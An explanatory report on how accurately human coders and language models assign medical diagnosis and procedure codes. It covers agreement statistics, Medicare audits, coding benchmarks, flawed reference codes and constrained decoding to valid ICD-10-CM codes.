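The coders had a kappa of 0.6, meaning their agreement achieved 60 percent of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

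Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each answer. *Reliability of Routinely Collected Hospital Data for Child Maltreatment Surveillance* (McKenzie, Scott and colleagues, 2011) gives enough detail to calculate it for a real case. An auditor visited 20 hospitals in Queensland, Australia, and recoded 923 children's admissions without seeing the original codes. The researchers sorted both sets of codes into three groups: definite maltreatment, possible maltreatment and unintentional injury.

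| Original coder's group | Auditor: definite | Auditor: possible | Auditor: unintentional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite | 182 | 19 | 4 | 205 |
| Possible | 52 | 181 | 21 | 254 |
| Unintentional | 1 | 7 | 456 | 464 |
| Total | 235 | 207 | 481 | 923 |

The original coders and the auditor agreed on 182 + 181 + 456 = 819 admissions, or 88.7 percent. To find the chance agreement, take each group in turn. The original coders put 22.2 percent of admissions in the definite group and the auditor put 25.5 percent there. If they had chosen independently, they would both have picked it for 22.2% × 25.5%, or 5.7 percent, of admissions. Doing the same for the other two groups and adding the results gives 38.0 percent. Kappa is then:

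(0.887 − 0.380) ÷ (1 − 0.380) = 0.818

This is a good result, but it depends on the mix of cases. The researchers chose the sample so that about half the admissions had a maltreatment code, whereas only about 0.3 percent of all children admitted to Australian hospitals had one.

Kappa can differ widely for the same raw agreement, depending on how often coders assign the code. If two coders agree on 90 of 100 records and each assigns a code to half of them, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.8. If each assigns it to only ten records, chance agreement rises to 82 percent, because they will usually agree by chance that the code doesn't apply, and kappa falls to 0.44. Comparing kappas from two studies can therefore be misleading if the condition was common in one and rare in the other.

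Some researchers therefore use other statistics. Park, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the reliability of pediatric emergency medicine billing code assignment*, used Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to how common each answer is. They compared doctors' billing codes with an auditor's for 150 visits to a children's emergency department in Vancouver. The doctors had only three codes to choose from, ranging from a simple condition to a complex one that needed prolonged observation.

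The doctors and the auditor chose the same code for 68.7 percent of visits. AC2, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.72. That correction normally lowers the figure, but AC2 was higher than the raw agreement because the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, such as level 2 instead of level 3.

Park and colleagues describe the agreement they found as "substantial", which on a common scale means 0.61 to 0.80, with anything above 0.80 counted as "excellent". But the doctors and the auditor disagreed about nearly a third of visits, even though they had only three answers to choose from. The study involved neither professional coders nor ICD or CPT codes, so it is useful here mainly because it shows that a short list of answers doesn't guarantee agreement.

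Correcting for chance agreement makes little difference when the list of codes is long, because two coders who choose a patient's main diagnosis from thousands of codes will rarely pick the same one by luck. If they agree on 80 percent of patients and chance agreement is 1 percent, kappa is 0.798.

### Training and detail

Coders need time to become consistent with a new code set. In *Field testing a new ICD coding system* (2022), Eastwood, Southern and colleagues trained six professional coders in Calgary, Canada, to use a draft of ICD-11, with 20 hours in a classroom and 40 hours of practice. Two of the coders then coded the same hospital records. After 40 records, their kappa for the main condition was only 0.50.

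The coders discussed their differences, got advice from experts and continued training. By the time they had coded 60 records, kappa had reached 0.88. Part of this improvement may have come from settling on shared habits, since two people who talk through their disagreements will code more alike even if a coder at another hospital would code differently.

Both kappas also come from an easier task than full coding. The researchers compared only the parent category, so BA41 (a heart attack) counted as agreement with BA41.0 (a particular type of heart attack). They acknowledge choosing this broader level to reach moderate agreement. The ICD-11 rules were still incomplete, which would have made it harder to agree on exact codes.

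A national exam in China directly measured how much accuracy coders lose when they code in more detail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision*, analyzed the answers of 58 participants, each from a different hospital. After a two-day online course, each participant used ICD-11 software to code 25 short case summaries or diagnoses.

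ICD-11 lets coders join several codes to describe one condition. For paralysis of one side of the body caused by an old brain hemorrhage, the right answer was MB53.Z/8B25.1, where MB53.Z is the code for the paralysis and 8B25.1 is the code for the cause. Accuracy was 92.2 percent when only the main part had to be right and 82.9 percent when the whole answer did.

Agreement among all 58 participants was 0.792 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for any number of coders. These are good results after two days' training, but the exam left out much of the job, including searching a long record for the relevant diagnoses and deciding how many conditions to code.

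Paleczny and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.672 for injury codes in ordinary use, with results ranging from 0.480 to 0.928. Trained people can therefore differ considerably over the same kind of record, and no single kappa describes human coding in general.

### What Medicare's random audits measure

American payment audits involve far more money and often produce more striking numbers, but they measure payment errors rather than coder accuracy. Medicare's Comprehensive Error Rate Testing program (CERT) takes a random sample of claims from each of several groups. Reviewers check whether Medicare should have paid each claim and, if so, whether it paid the right amount. The government's manual for the program, in a 2026 revision that AAPC hosts, counts both overpayments and underpayments as improper.

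According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data*, 6.55 percent of payments in fiscal 2025, about $28.8 billion, were improper. The reviewers examined 37,651 claims from July 2023 to June 2024. CMS, which runs Medicare, stresses that the rate does not measure fraud. A payment can be improper because somebody left out a required document.

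Incorrect coding accounted for 11.1 percent of the improper payments, or 0.7 percent of everything Medicare paid through this part of the program. Insufficient documentation accounted for 53.0 percent of the improper payments. Most of the rest involved care that the reviewers did not consider medically necessary, or claims with no documentation.

Since 2004, improper payments have ranged from 3.6 percent of the total in 2008 to 12.7 percent in 2014, while incorrect coding has stayed between 0.7 and 1.6 percent. Most of the increase from 2008 to 2014 came from insufficient documentation, which rose from 0.6 to 8.2 percent.

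The 0.7 percent is a share of dollars, so it does not mean that coders are 99.3 percent accurate. An error on an expensive operation counts for more than one on a blood test, and a wrong code counts only if it affects the payment. If a coder reported N18.32 for a patient with stage 3a kidney disease, and Medicare paid the same amount as for the correct code, N18.31, CERT would record no improper payment.

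HHS's categories also don't fully match what a coder would call a coding error. In 327 sampled claims from skilled nursing facilities, reviewers changed the level of the payment code after reading the records, but HHS lists these claims under insufficient documentation. Its "incorrect coding" category includes mistakes about where a patient went after leaving the hospital, which don't involve choosing an ICD or CPT code. When a provider sends no record, reviewers can't tell whether the code was right.

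### Audits of codes already under suspicion

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, another part of Medicare. The government pays them more for members whose diagnoses suggest they will need expensive care, so an unsupported diagnosis can bring in extra money. The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) audits diagnoses it considers likely to be wrong.

One of these audits, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2026), examined the insurer Priority Health. The medical records did not support the diagnosis codes in 252 of 300 sampled enrollee-years, or 84 percent. An enrollee-year is one member's coverage for one year. The auditors estimated that Medicare overpaid Priority Health by at least $4.4 million for 2018 and 2019. The insurer disputed some of the findings and rejected all of the recommendations.

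Another audit, HHS OIG's *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026), found no support for any of the 97 acute stroke codes it examined, each for a different patient. An acute stroke is one happening at the time. All the codes came from doctors' records, and none of the patients had a hospital record of an acute stroke in the same year. People having a stroke normally go to a hospital, so the codes were already suspect before the audit. Some of the doctors may have meant a past stroke.

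The auditors chose these groups because previous audits had found many errors in them. Their results show how well the government can find bad codes, and can't be applied to codes in general. For example, an insurer might submit 100,000 diagnosis codes, of which 1,000 are in high-risk groups. If 84 percent of those and 5 percent of the others are unsupported, 5.8 percent of all the codes are unsupported.

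The estimate for Medicare Advantage as a whole is much closer to that figure than to 84 percent. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B* reports an improper payment rate of 6.09 percent for fiscal 2025. The main cause was that insurers had not supplied enough documentation for their members' diagnoses. This rate also measures the share of payments, rather than codes, that were improper.

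Audits of this kind also begin with codes an insurer has submitted, so they are badly suited to finding missed codes. A doctor may have chosen an unsupported code during a visit, without any professional coder seeing the record.

### Why coders disagree

Poor documentation is the most commonly cited cause of coding errors. CHKS found that English coders often relied on discharge summaries to meet their deadlines, although the summaries were frequently incomplete. Paper notes in bad condition also slowed coders down. Sometimes a coder finished before the laboratory had examined a tissue sample, and nobody updated the diagnosis when the result arrived.

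In Queensland, the original coders and the auditor disagreed in 33 cases about whether to assign any maltreatment code at all. McKenzie and colleagues reviewed the records and found some sign of risk in every case, but no clear statement from the doctor about whether maltreatment had occurred, so a more careful coder might not have helped.

In Vancouver, doctors and the auditor agreed on 75.9 percent of visits that involved a trainee and 59.7 percent of those that didn't. Better notes may also explain this gap, since trainees tend to write fuller notes, according to earlier research that Park and colleagues cite. But trainees may have seen simpler patients, which could explain some of the gap.

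The coding rules leave room for disagreement. Under English guidance, coders must always record certain comorbidities but include others only if they are clinically relevant to the stay. CHKS's auditors found that doctors were not marking which conditions were relevant. Two coders following the same rule could therefore disagree about whether an old complaint is relevant and produce different lists.

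Coders are especially likely to disagree about secondary diagnoses. A patient has one primary diagnosis but may have any number of others, so coders can disagree about how many to include as well as which codes to use. The Queensland auditor assigned more than one type of maltreatment in 22 percent of the relevant cases, while the original coders did so in 6 percent. The auditor identified psychological abuse in 25 cases, and the original coders had recorded it in two of them.

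The Calgary team had similar trouble with harm caused by medical care, such as an injury during treatment. At the first hospital, the ICD-11 coders found only 31.3 percent of the harms that nurses had found in the same records. But the two groups followed different instructions, with the coders relying on coding rules and the nurses on clinical knowledge. Eastwood and colleagues had not given either group definitions of each harm.

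### Payment incentives

Money can influence coding, but the evidence is less clear than it might appear from the audits. Among claims for visits by established patients in the CERT sample, the records supported a cheaper code than the doctor had billed in 120 claims and a more expensive one in seven. If the errors were random, the two numbers should have been much closer.

Doctors who exaggerate their work would produce this pattern, and so would doctors who do the work but don't write it down. An auditor who sees only the record can't distinguish the two.

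The Vancouver doctors had less reason to exaggerate because their pay did not depend on the codes. They chose a lower code than the auditor in 27 of the 47 cases where they disagreed. This fits the idea that payment pushes codes upward, but the study was small, and Canada's three-level system differs from Medicare's.

CHKS found that English hospitals consistently recorded too few comorbidities, even though recording one can raise the price of a stay. The direction of the pricing error depended partly on which cases the auditors examined. In the samples that concentrated on comorbidities, hospitals had undercharged by 0.7 percent overall. In the samples that local paying bodies chose, often because they were worried about the bills, hospitals had overcharged by 0.5 percent.

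### When the auditor is wrong

All of these accuracy figures assume that the auditor is right. In Vancouver, the auditor was an emergency doctor and co-author of the study who worked from information that two students had extracted from the records. The auditor flagged seven of the 150 records as poorly documented. In two of them, the auditor would have chosen the same code as the treating doctor if the notes had contained the necessary details. The treating doctor had seen the patient and may well have been right.

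Even preparing an answer key can require negotiation. For the Chinese exam, two experienced coders agreed on the correct answers, and a third settled any differences. Most audits of real records have no such procedure, or at least don't report one.

An auditor's mistakes can make a coder's error rate look higher than it is. Suppose a coder is right 90 percent of the time and an auditor 95 percent, and their errors are independent. Both will be right in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent of cases. If they never make the same mistake, the auditor will mark 14.5 percent of the coder's answers wrong, although only 10 percent are.

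Shared mistakes, by contrast, make coding look more accurate than it is. If the coder and the auditor learned the same outdated rule, they will agree on the wrong code and the audit will count it as correct. An auditor who can see the original code may also be inclined to accept it, which is why McKenzie and colleagues hid the original codes from their auditors. The same problems arise when researchers score a language model against reference codes, except that those codes often come from routine hospital work that nobody has audited.

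## How do models compare with human coders on whole patient records?

*MedCode* (2026), a benchmark from Vals AI, a company that compares AI models on professional work, tests models on the records of 2,755 whole hospital stays. Two certified coders coded each stay independently, then settled their differences together. They could use Codify, a professional lookup tool, but no AI. Each model had to list the primary and secondary diagnoses for each stay as ICD-10-CM codes.

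These are some of the 109 results as of November 19, 2026:

| Rank | Model | Maker | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 63.57% |
| 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 59.06% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 58.80% |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 56.07% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53.51% |
| 13 | GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 52.73% |
| 19 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 49.80% |
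| 29 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 48.49% |

Newer models often did worse than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost 14 points below Claude Opus 5 despite using more than twice as many tokens per record, and GPT-6 Astra scored below GPT-5.1. Vals AI doesn't explain why. The newer models may be leaving out codes they are unsure of, but that is a guess.

Most errors were missed codes. Nearly all the models did better on primary diagnoses than on secondary ones, and they rarely confused the two. The best models still did poorly when Vals AI checked only the category, counting any N18 code as right for N18.31, so their main problem was overlooking diagnoses rather than getting the details wrong. They were good at common physical conditions such as type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure, but much weaker on mental health and on Z codes, which include Z79.84 for long-term use of diabetes tablets.

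MedCode may not detect extra codes that the record doesn't support. Vals AI's breakdown of the results has categories for correct, mismatched and missing codes, but none for extra ones. If the main score works the same way, adding unsupported codes doesn't lower it.

The leaderboard also has no human score. Vals AI doesn't report how often its two coders agreed before they conferred, so readers can't tell whether another certified coder would have scored 70 percent or 95 percent.

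### What models get wrong

Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the errors in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*. They had two experts code each of 207 outpatient notes and sent disagreements to arbitration. They tested models on 120 of the notes. With a very short prompt, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1, 0.43. An earlier version of the same model reached 0.56 with detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning.

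Those models, which are now old, tended to overcode, adding plausible codes that the visit didn't need. They often coded a symptom as well as the diagnosis that explained it. For example, a model gave R26.2 (difficulty walking) alongside M51.27 (a displaced spinal disc), which already accounted for the difficulty. They also coded suspected conditions as if the doctor had confirmed them, which outpatient coding rules don't allow.

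In one case, a model mistook an ordinary hemoglobin result for hemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and gave the patient a diabetes code. Yuan and colleagues don't know how common such misreadings are. They prefer overcoding to undercoding because a human coder can delete an extra code more easily than notice a missing one, though this advantage depends on someone checking the codes.

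In many other errors, only the most detailed part of the code was wrong. One model coded pain in the right knee (M25.561) when the note described the left (M25.562). Models also confused the codes for a disease with and without complications.

Models had even more trouble with left and right in an August 2026 study of orthopedic notes. According to HCC Buddy's *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT*, they got 91.5 percent of CPT codes right but only 23.9 percent of ICD-10 codes, and their most common error was in the side of the body. The study covered just three procedures, so the models had few CPT codes to choose between. One was carpal tunnel release, a wrist operation that has the same CPT code for either hand, but the ICD-10 code for the diagnosis is G56.01 for the right and G56.02 for the left.

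Near misses explain less than half of the gap to a perfect score in Yuan and colleagues' tests. When the researchers also accepted codes that matched only at a broader level, up to two levels above the most detailed one, the best score with the short prompt rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

They also tried showing models the codes closely related to their first answers and letting them choose again. This raised the weaker Claude 3 Haiku's score from 0.42 to 0.47, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 0.56 with its better prompt. Even a perfect choice among the related codes would have raised Sonnet's score only to 0.66. If a model overlooks a diagnosis entirely, the missing code may not be closely related to any of the codes it chose.

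Vals AI found that most errors were missed codes, while Yuan and colleagues emphasize overcoding. The difference could come from the type of record, since the record of a long hospital stay contains many more diagnoses to overlook than a short outpatient note. It could also arise because MedCode apparently has no category for extra codes.

### A single code per visit

An ordinary doctor's visit usually gets one CPT code from a short list, but the choice depends largely on how complex the doctor's decisions were. Coders rate the patient's problems, the data the doctor reviewed and the risk of the treatment. The visit qualifies for a level if at least two of the three ratings reach it.

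Suppose the patient with diabetes and kidney disease comes in for a routine visit and the doctor renews the metformin. Managing a prescription counts as moderate risk, and two stable chronic illnesses also count as moderate, so the visit is moderate whatever data the doctor reviewed. But a coder might treat the kidney disease as part of the diabetes and count only one illness, which rates as low. The level would then depend on how many tests the doctor ordered or reviewed.

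Experts often disagree about CPT E/M codes. In *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models*, Nassar, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe ProFees, a system that Oracle built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For 117 visits, they compared the code that a professional coder had approved for billing with the code that Oracle's own medical expert chose. The two agreed on 52 visits (44 percent), so a model that copied the professional coder perfectly would have scored 44 percent against the expert.

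On 99 other visits, ProFees was about 37 percentage points more accurate than a commercial coding program and about 5 points more accurate than the best single prompt. Nassar and colleagues publish only these differences, so ProFees could be highly accurate or just more accurate than a poor competitor.

The expert who coded the test visits also helped refine the prompts and wrote explanations for the examples ProFees uses, so some of the gain may come from learning that person's habits. This is less of a concern because the researchers say the pattern also held on the test visits where the expert and the professional coder agreed.

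### When the reference codes are wrong

Much of the research on automated coding uses MIMIC, a free collection of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) points out that nobody had systematically checked the codes in MIMIC-III, an earlier version with 52,726 admissions. Searle and colleagues estimated that recoding it all would take two coders about 115 weeks and cost $316,000.

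They instead used software to read the list of diagnoses in each discharge summary, look for the 400 most common codes, and compare the results with the codes the hospital had assigned. For the ten most common codes, between 0 and 35 percent of occurrences seemed to be missing. The code for high blood pressure, the most common, was potentially missing 3,312 times, or 16 percent. Patients with longer lists of diagnoses tended to have more missing codes, as you would expect if hurried coders overlook more in complicated cases.

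The 35 percent is the highest figure for any single code, and it may be an overestimate. When a coder and a PhD student checked a sample of the apparently missing codes, they judged 88 percent of them correct. The software also read only the list of diagnoses, so it couldn't detect when the hospital's coder had found more detail elsewhere and rightly used a more specific code. Searle and colleagues suspect that this happened with blood infections. The figure could also be too low, because their method can't find a code that both the software and the hospital missed.

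Gaps in hospital coding make good models look worse than they are. If a patient has high blood pressure and the hospital forgot to code it, a model that correctly includes the code is marked wrong, which lowers its precision.

A model's score can change substantially when different people code the same records. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) examined 354 MIMIC-III documents that coders had recoded for another dataset. On average, the new codes overlapped with the original ones by only 37 percent. Li and colleagues also scored PLM-ICD, a conventional classifier, against both sets. Of its eight most confident codes per document, 78 percent matched the original codes and 55 percent matched the new ones.

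Some of this difference has causes other than disagreement about patients. The new coders worked in ICD-10, and their codes were then converted to ICD-9 to match the originals, which can introduce mismatches. They also assigned about 12 codes per document instead of 18, which left PLM-ICD fewer codes to match.

Li and colleagues then had medical professionals mark the passages that supported codes in 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of MIMIC. Their annotations covered 93 percent of the hospital's codes. This may be partly because the annotators started from the existing codes, but the two projects also differed in other ways.

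Flawed reference codes may help a model trained on codes from the same hospital, because it can learn the coders' habits and mistakes. In Yock and colleagues' tests on MIMIC-IV, PLM-ICD, which had been trained on the hospital's codes, beat every system built on a language model on common codes. But on Yuan and colleagues' outpatient notes, PLM-ICD scored 0.25, behind most of the language models.

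Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, achieved some of the best results for a language model by training BioMistral, a small medical model, on about 100,000 discharge summaries from a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. It reached an F1 of 0.78 on other summaries from the same hospital. The score is useful to the hospital, but it measures agreement with the hospital's own coders, so it doesn't mean that BioMistral codes better than Claude Opus 5.

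### The ceiling set by a second coder

Suppose two coders each list ten codes for the same hospital stay, and eight codes are on both lists. A model gives exactly the same codes as the first coder. Against the second coder's list, its precision and recall are both 8/10, so its F1 is 0.8. The model appears to get a fifth of its codes wrong, even if the first coder was right about all ten.

Other measures give very different results for the same two lists. The Jaccard score is the number of shared codes divided by the number of distinct codes on either list, here 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. Exact match requires the lists to be identical, so it gives 0.

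A model that has learned the second coder's habits could exceed 0.8, so that limit isn't strict. The limit also changes if the coders confer. If they keep the eight shared codes, both of the first coder's other codes and one of the second coder's, the final list has 11 codes. Against that list, the first coder's original codes have an F1 of 0.95 and the second coder's have 0.86. MedCode's coders also settled their differences, so a human might score well above their initial level of agreement. But a coder who helped write the answers has an advantage, so a third coder would give a fairer human score.

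Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* that researchers should report exact match and Jaccard scores because these are common measures of human coding. On MIMIC, none of six conventional models matched the full list of codes for more than 1.1 percent of stays, while human coders in a British study did so for 54 percent of 50 episodes. PLM-ICD's Jaccard scores were between 42 and 47 percent. Gan and colleagues compare its results with the median accuracy of 83.2 percent in British audits and conclude that it is at best about half as good as an average human.

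This comparison is biased against the model. The British coders worked on different patients under different rules, and the audits didn't all define accuracy the same way. MIMIC's patients were also unusually ill, and exact match becomes harder with every additional code. If a coder has a 95 percent chance of getting each code right, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect list is 77 percent with five codes and 44 percent with 16. The MIMIC-IV summaries that Li and colleagues studied had about 16 codes each.

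Benchmarks can also make coding look too easy. Of 25 studies that Gan and colleagues examined, eight reported results only for the 50 most common codes. Those codes make up 34 percent of all the codes assigned in MIMIC-III, and no hospital stay could be fully coded with them. The 800 most common codes fully cover only about 20 percent of stays. The usual scores ignore the order of the codes, although the first diagnosis has a large effect on what the hospital earns.

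### What a fair comparison needs

To compare a model fairly with a human coder, researchers should give both the same records and the same lookup tools. An independent reviewer should judge the codes without knowing which came from the model. If researchers instead use one person's codes as the reference, they should score both the model and a second person against those codes in the same way.

An early comparison, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Extraction of International Classification of Diseases Codes* (Simmons, Takkavatakarn and colleagues, 2024), met few of these conditions. It gave 50 hospital notes to six models and one human coder. GPT-4 did best but agreed with the coder on only 15.2 percent of codes, or 26.4 percent at the category level. The coder used professional coding software, while the models had only a standard prompt. The coder's answers were also the reference,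 so the study could not detect the coder's mistakes. The models listed more codes per note, with medians from 5 to 11 against the coder's 4, but without a second coder it's hard to know how many of the extra codes were mistakes.

*Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2025) scored humans and models by the same standard on 100 operations for meningioma, a tumor of the membranes around the brain. Each assigned codes from OPS, Germany's list of procedures. To pass the stricter of the two tests, the codes for an operation had to include every code it justified and nothing the report didn't describe. The hospital's professional coders passed in 94 percent of cases, a version of ChatGPT customized for coding in 83 percent, and the surgeons in 69 percent.

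The professional coders had an advantage because they were revising the surgeons' codes. The models also had help with neuromonitoring, which tracks nerve function during an operation. The surgeons' most common mistake was to leave it out or miscode it, but the researchers told the models whenever a surgeon had used it, because operative reports don't routinely mention it. That makes the customized model's win over the surgeons less impressive. On the easier test, which required only the essential codes and no unsupported ones, the surgeons passed in 99 percent of cases and the customized model in 89 percent.

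The models also invented codes, even though they had the full OPS catalog. Lehmann and colleagues found that the customized model did so in 7 percent of cases and the standard GPT-4o in 15 percent. One invented code, 5-830.4, came with a plausible description of a way to stop bleeding.

A specialized system beat professional coders in a July 2026 study of CPT coding, according to HCC Buddy's *General-purpose AI coded complex surgery at 5% to 12.5% exact-match*. The system, a commercial tool called ProCode, got the exact set of codes right for 80 percent of 40 complex operations, more than any other method, including a team of outside coders. Three general-purpose models did so for between 5 and 12.5 percent. Six of the study's eight authors have ties to the company that makes ProCode, so the result needs independent confirmation.

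Blind judging removes one source of bias. In *Large Language Models Improve Coding Accuracy and Reimbursement*, two specialists in newborn care independently judged the diagnoses of 100 infants without knowing whether they came from human coders, GPT-4o or o3-mini. The study favored the models. However, the infants were relatively simple cases who didn't need help with breathing, and the models chose from a standardized list of diagnoses. Doctors may also accept a diagnosis that makes medical sense even if the notes don't state it clearly enough for a coder to report it.

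Outside medicine, *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), a study of qualitative coding (labeling text by theme), shows why it matters to judge the codes themselves. Pairs of human coders had an average Jaccard score of about 0.52, while models and humans averaged 0.30. Some models agreed with each other more than the humans did, scoring up to 0.68. Low agreement with people might mean that the models were wrong or that they interpreted the text differently, so the researchers had experts judge the labels blind. The high agreement between models is also a reason not to use one model to confirm another's codes.

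*Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* compared a model's agreement with a doctor to the agreement between two doctors. The model and the first doctor each labeled 303 hospital admission notes with signs and symptoms from a list of 404, and a second doctor labeled 100 of the notes. Kappa was 0.69 between the model and the first doctor and 0.73 between the two doctors, so the model agreed with the first doctor almost as well as the second doctor did. The model was somewhat more likely to add labels the first doctor hadn't chosen. Of the model's labels, 68 percent matched the first doctor's, compared with 77 percent when the researchers scored one doctor against the other.

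## Does restricting output to valid codes solve the problem?

Developers can guarantee that every code a system returns exists. They can use a classifier with one output per code, reject unlisted codes after a language model writes them, or block those codes while the model is writing (constrained decoding). With any of these methods, the system can still return a code that is wrong for the patient.

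A classifier scores every code on its list and returns those above a cutoff. PLM-ICD, the conventional classifier in the earlier tests, works this way. It can't return the invented code N18.33 because that code isn't on its list. But a classifier learns each code from past examples, and there are none for a code that first appears this October.

Checking codes afterward is the simplest option for a model that writes them as text. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026), the program that reads the models' answers discards any invalid codes. This can turn an invented code into a missed one. If a model writes E11.22 and N18.33 for the patient with diabetes and stage 3a kidney disease, discarding N18.33 leaves the stage uncoded. The program could instead ask the model again or send the record to a human coder.

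Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is generating its output. *PackMonitor* (2026), which uses it to prevent invented software package names, describes it as blocking invalid continuations before the model generates them.

### One character at a time

The usual tool for restricting output to valid codes is a prefix tree, in which codes that begin with the same characters share a branch. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, built one from the 74,719 codes in the ICD-10-CM edition that took effect in October 2025. The codes contain 555,723 characters in total, but the tree needs only 104,709 nodes because so many codes begin alike.

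Suppose a model is writing N18.31, the code for stage 3a kidney disease, and has reached N18:

| Written so far | Allowed next | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| N18 | The decimal point | Everything else |
| N18. | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 9 | 0, 7, 8 |
| N18.3 | 0, 1 or 2 | 3 to 9, and stopping here |
| N18.31 | Stopping here | Any further character |

At each step, the software sets the probabilities of the blocked tokens to zero and scales up the rest so they add up to 100 percent again. The model then chooses the next token as usual. It can't stop at N18.3, which is now only a heading, or write N18.33, which doesn't exist.

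Tokens often cover several characters. After "N18.", the software would have to allow the token "31" and block the token "33", and it must check every token in the model's vocabulary this way at every point in the tree. Xu and Bouyarmane's method prepares a list of 100,000 entries in 67 milliseconds. But according to the same paper, OpenAI allowed lists of only up to 1,000 entries and Google's Gemini failed at about 120, so neither could have handled all of ICD-10-CM.

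Xu and Bouyarmane also tested a model on the full ICD-10-CM list. Every answer was a valid code, but none was correct. They attribute this to the model's ability rather than the tree. They say little about the test, so the result isn't a useful estimate of how accurately models code, but it does show that a model can produce only valid codes and still get every one wrong.

### Single-token codes in CPTCoder

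Wang and colleagues' system, CPTCoder, avoids the tree by making each CPT code a single token. They added 365 of these tokens to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and trained it on 30,938 hospital reports. Its output can contain only those tokens, separators such as commas, and an end-of-list marker. The system also gives each code a confidence score.

Its micro-F1 was 0.61 on reports from MIMIC, the Boston hospital dataset, and 0.51 on 298 reports from another hospital. The same Llama model with ordinary training scored 0.49 and 0.46. The MIMIC test was deliberately hard. In 88 percent of its reports, the full combination of codes never occurred in the training data, and more than a third of the reports contained a code with five or fewer training examples.

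Wang and colleagues compared two versions of the model on the MIMIC test, one that wrote codes in ordinary tokens and one that wrote them as single tokens. With single tokens, wrong codes fell from 36.75 to 24.31 percent of predicted codes. Near misses, or wrong codes that resembled a right one, fell from 26.16 to 17.05 percent.

Both versions used constrained decoding, so neither could invent a code, and the improvement came entirely from choosing better among valid codes. The comparison can't measure how much constrained decoding helped, because both versions used it.

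The researchers' explanation is that ordinary tokens split codes into overlapping runs of digits, which makes similar codes easy to confuse. The results only weakly support this. Near misses fell by 35 percent, but other wrong codes fell by 31 percent, so the model got better at avoiding all kinds of wrong code. The definition of a near miss is also loose. Up to three of the five digits may differ, so 76942 (ultrasound guidance for a needle) counts as a near miss for 71046 (a chest X-ray).

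The single tokens may have helped for another reason. Wang and colleagues gave each new token a starting value based mostly on the words of the code's official description, so the model began training with some information about what each code meant. The version with ordinary tokens didn't start with this information, and the test doesn't separate its effect from the effect of using single tokens.

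The 365 codes are a small part of CPT. The researchers also prepared a larger, less carefully matched collection that contains 3,119 different codes. CPTCoder can't correctly code a procedure outside its 365, and adding a code requires a new token and another round of testing.

### What a proof of validity covers

Yu (2025), in *Hybrid-Code v2*, separates two kinds of error that many papers group as hallucination. Type I errors are codes that don't exist, and Type II errors are real codes for conditions the patient doesn't have. These roughly match what this report calls invented codes and wrong valid codes.

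Yu's system uses a language model and a table of known terms to propose ICD-10 codes, and each code must pass five checks. The code must exist, the record must contain evidence for it, the record must contain no statement that the patient lacks the condition, the condition must be current, and the code must not conflict with an exclusion rule. Yu proves that the system never returns a Type I error, because the first check rejects any code that isn't on the official list.

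Nothing similar is possible for Type II errors. The checks for evidence, denial and timing can fail because they rely on text similarity and patterns such as "ruled out". Yu also guarantees that every returned code has supporting text, but this means only that the evidence check found text it counted as support. On 5,000 MIMIC-III notes, 12 percent of the returned codes were still wrong.

The paper's figures should be read with caution. The abstract gives 92 percent precision, but the results table gives 88 percent. When Yu switched off the check for denial, 8 percent of the codes reportedly didn't exist, although the lookup that should have caught them was apparently still running. In one setting, GPT-4 reportedly had 90 percent precision even though 18 percent of its codes didn't exist, which is possible only if some of the reference codes didn't exist either. Outdated reference codes might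 explain part of this, since one of the paper's examples gives the outdated code N18.3 as the right answer for stage 3 kidney disease.

### From an obvious error to a plausible one

The main objection to constrained decoding is that it can replace an invented code, which software can detect, with a real but wrong one that nobody has any reason to question.

Suppose the doctor wrote "stage 3a" and the model has reached N18.3. These made-up probabilities show what happens when the software blocks the invented code:

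| Next digit | Code | For this patient | Unrestricted | With N18.33 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N18.30 | Wrong valid code | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | N18.31 | Right | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | N18.32 | Wrong valid code | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | N18.33 | Invented code | 50% | 0% |

The chance of a correct code doubles from 15 to 30 percent, but so does the chance of a wrong valid code, from 35 to 70 percent. If the model always takes the most likely digit, it will write N18.32 every time.

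If a system checks codes after generation and sends the invalid ones to a coder, the coder reviews half of these cases, and another 35 percent contain a wrong but valid code. If it instead keeps asking the model until it gets a valid code, 30 percent of cases end up right and 70 percent wrong, the same as with blocking.

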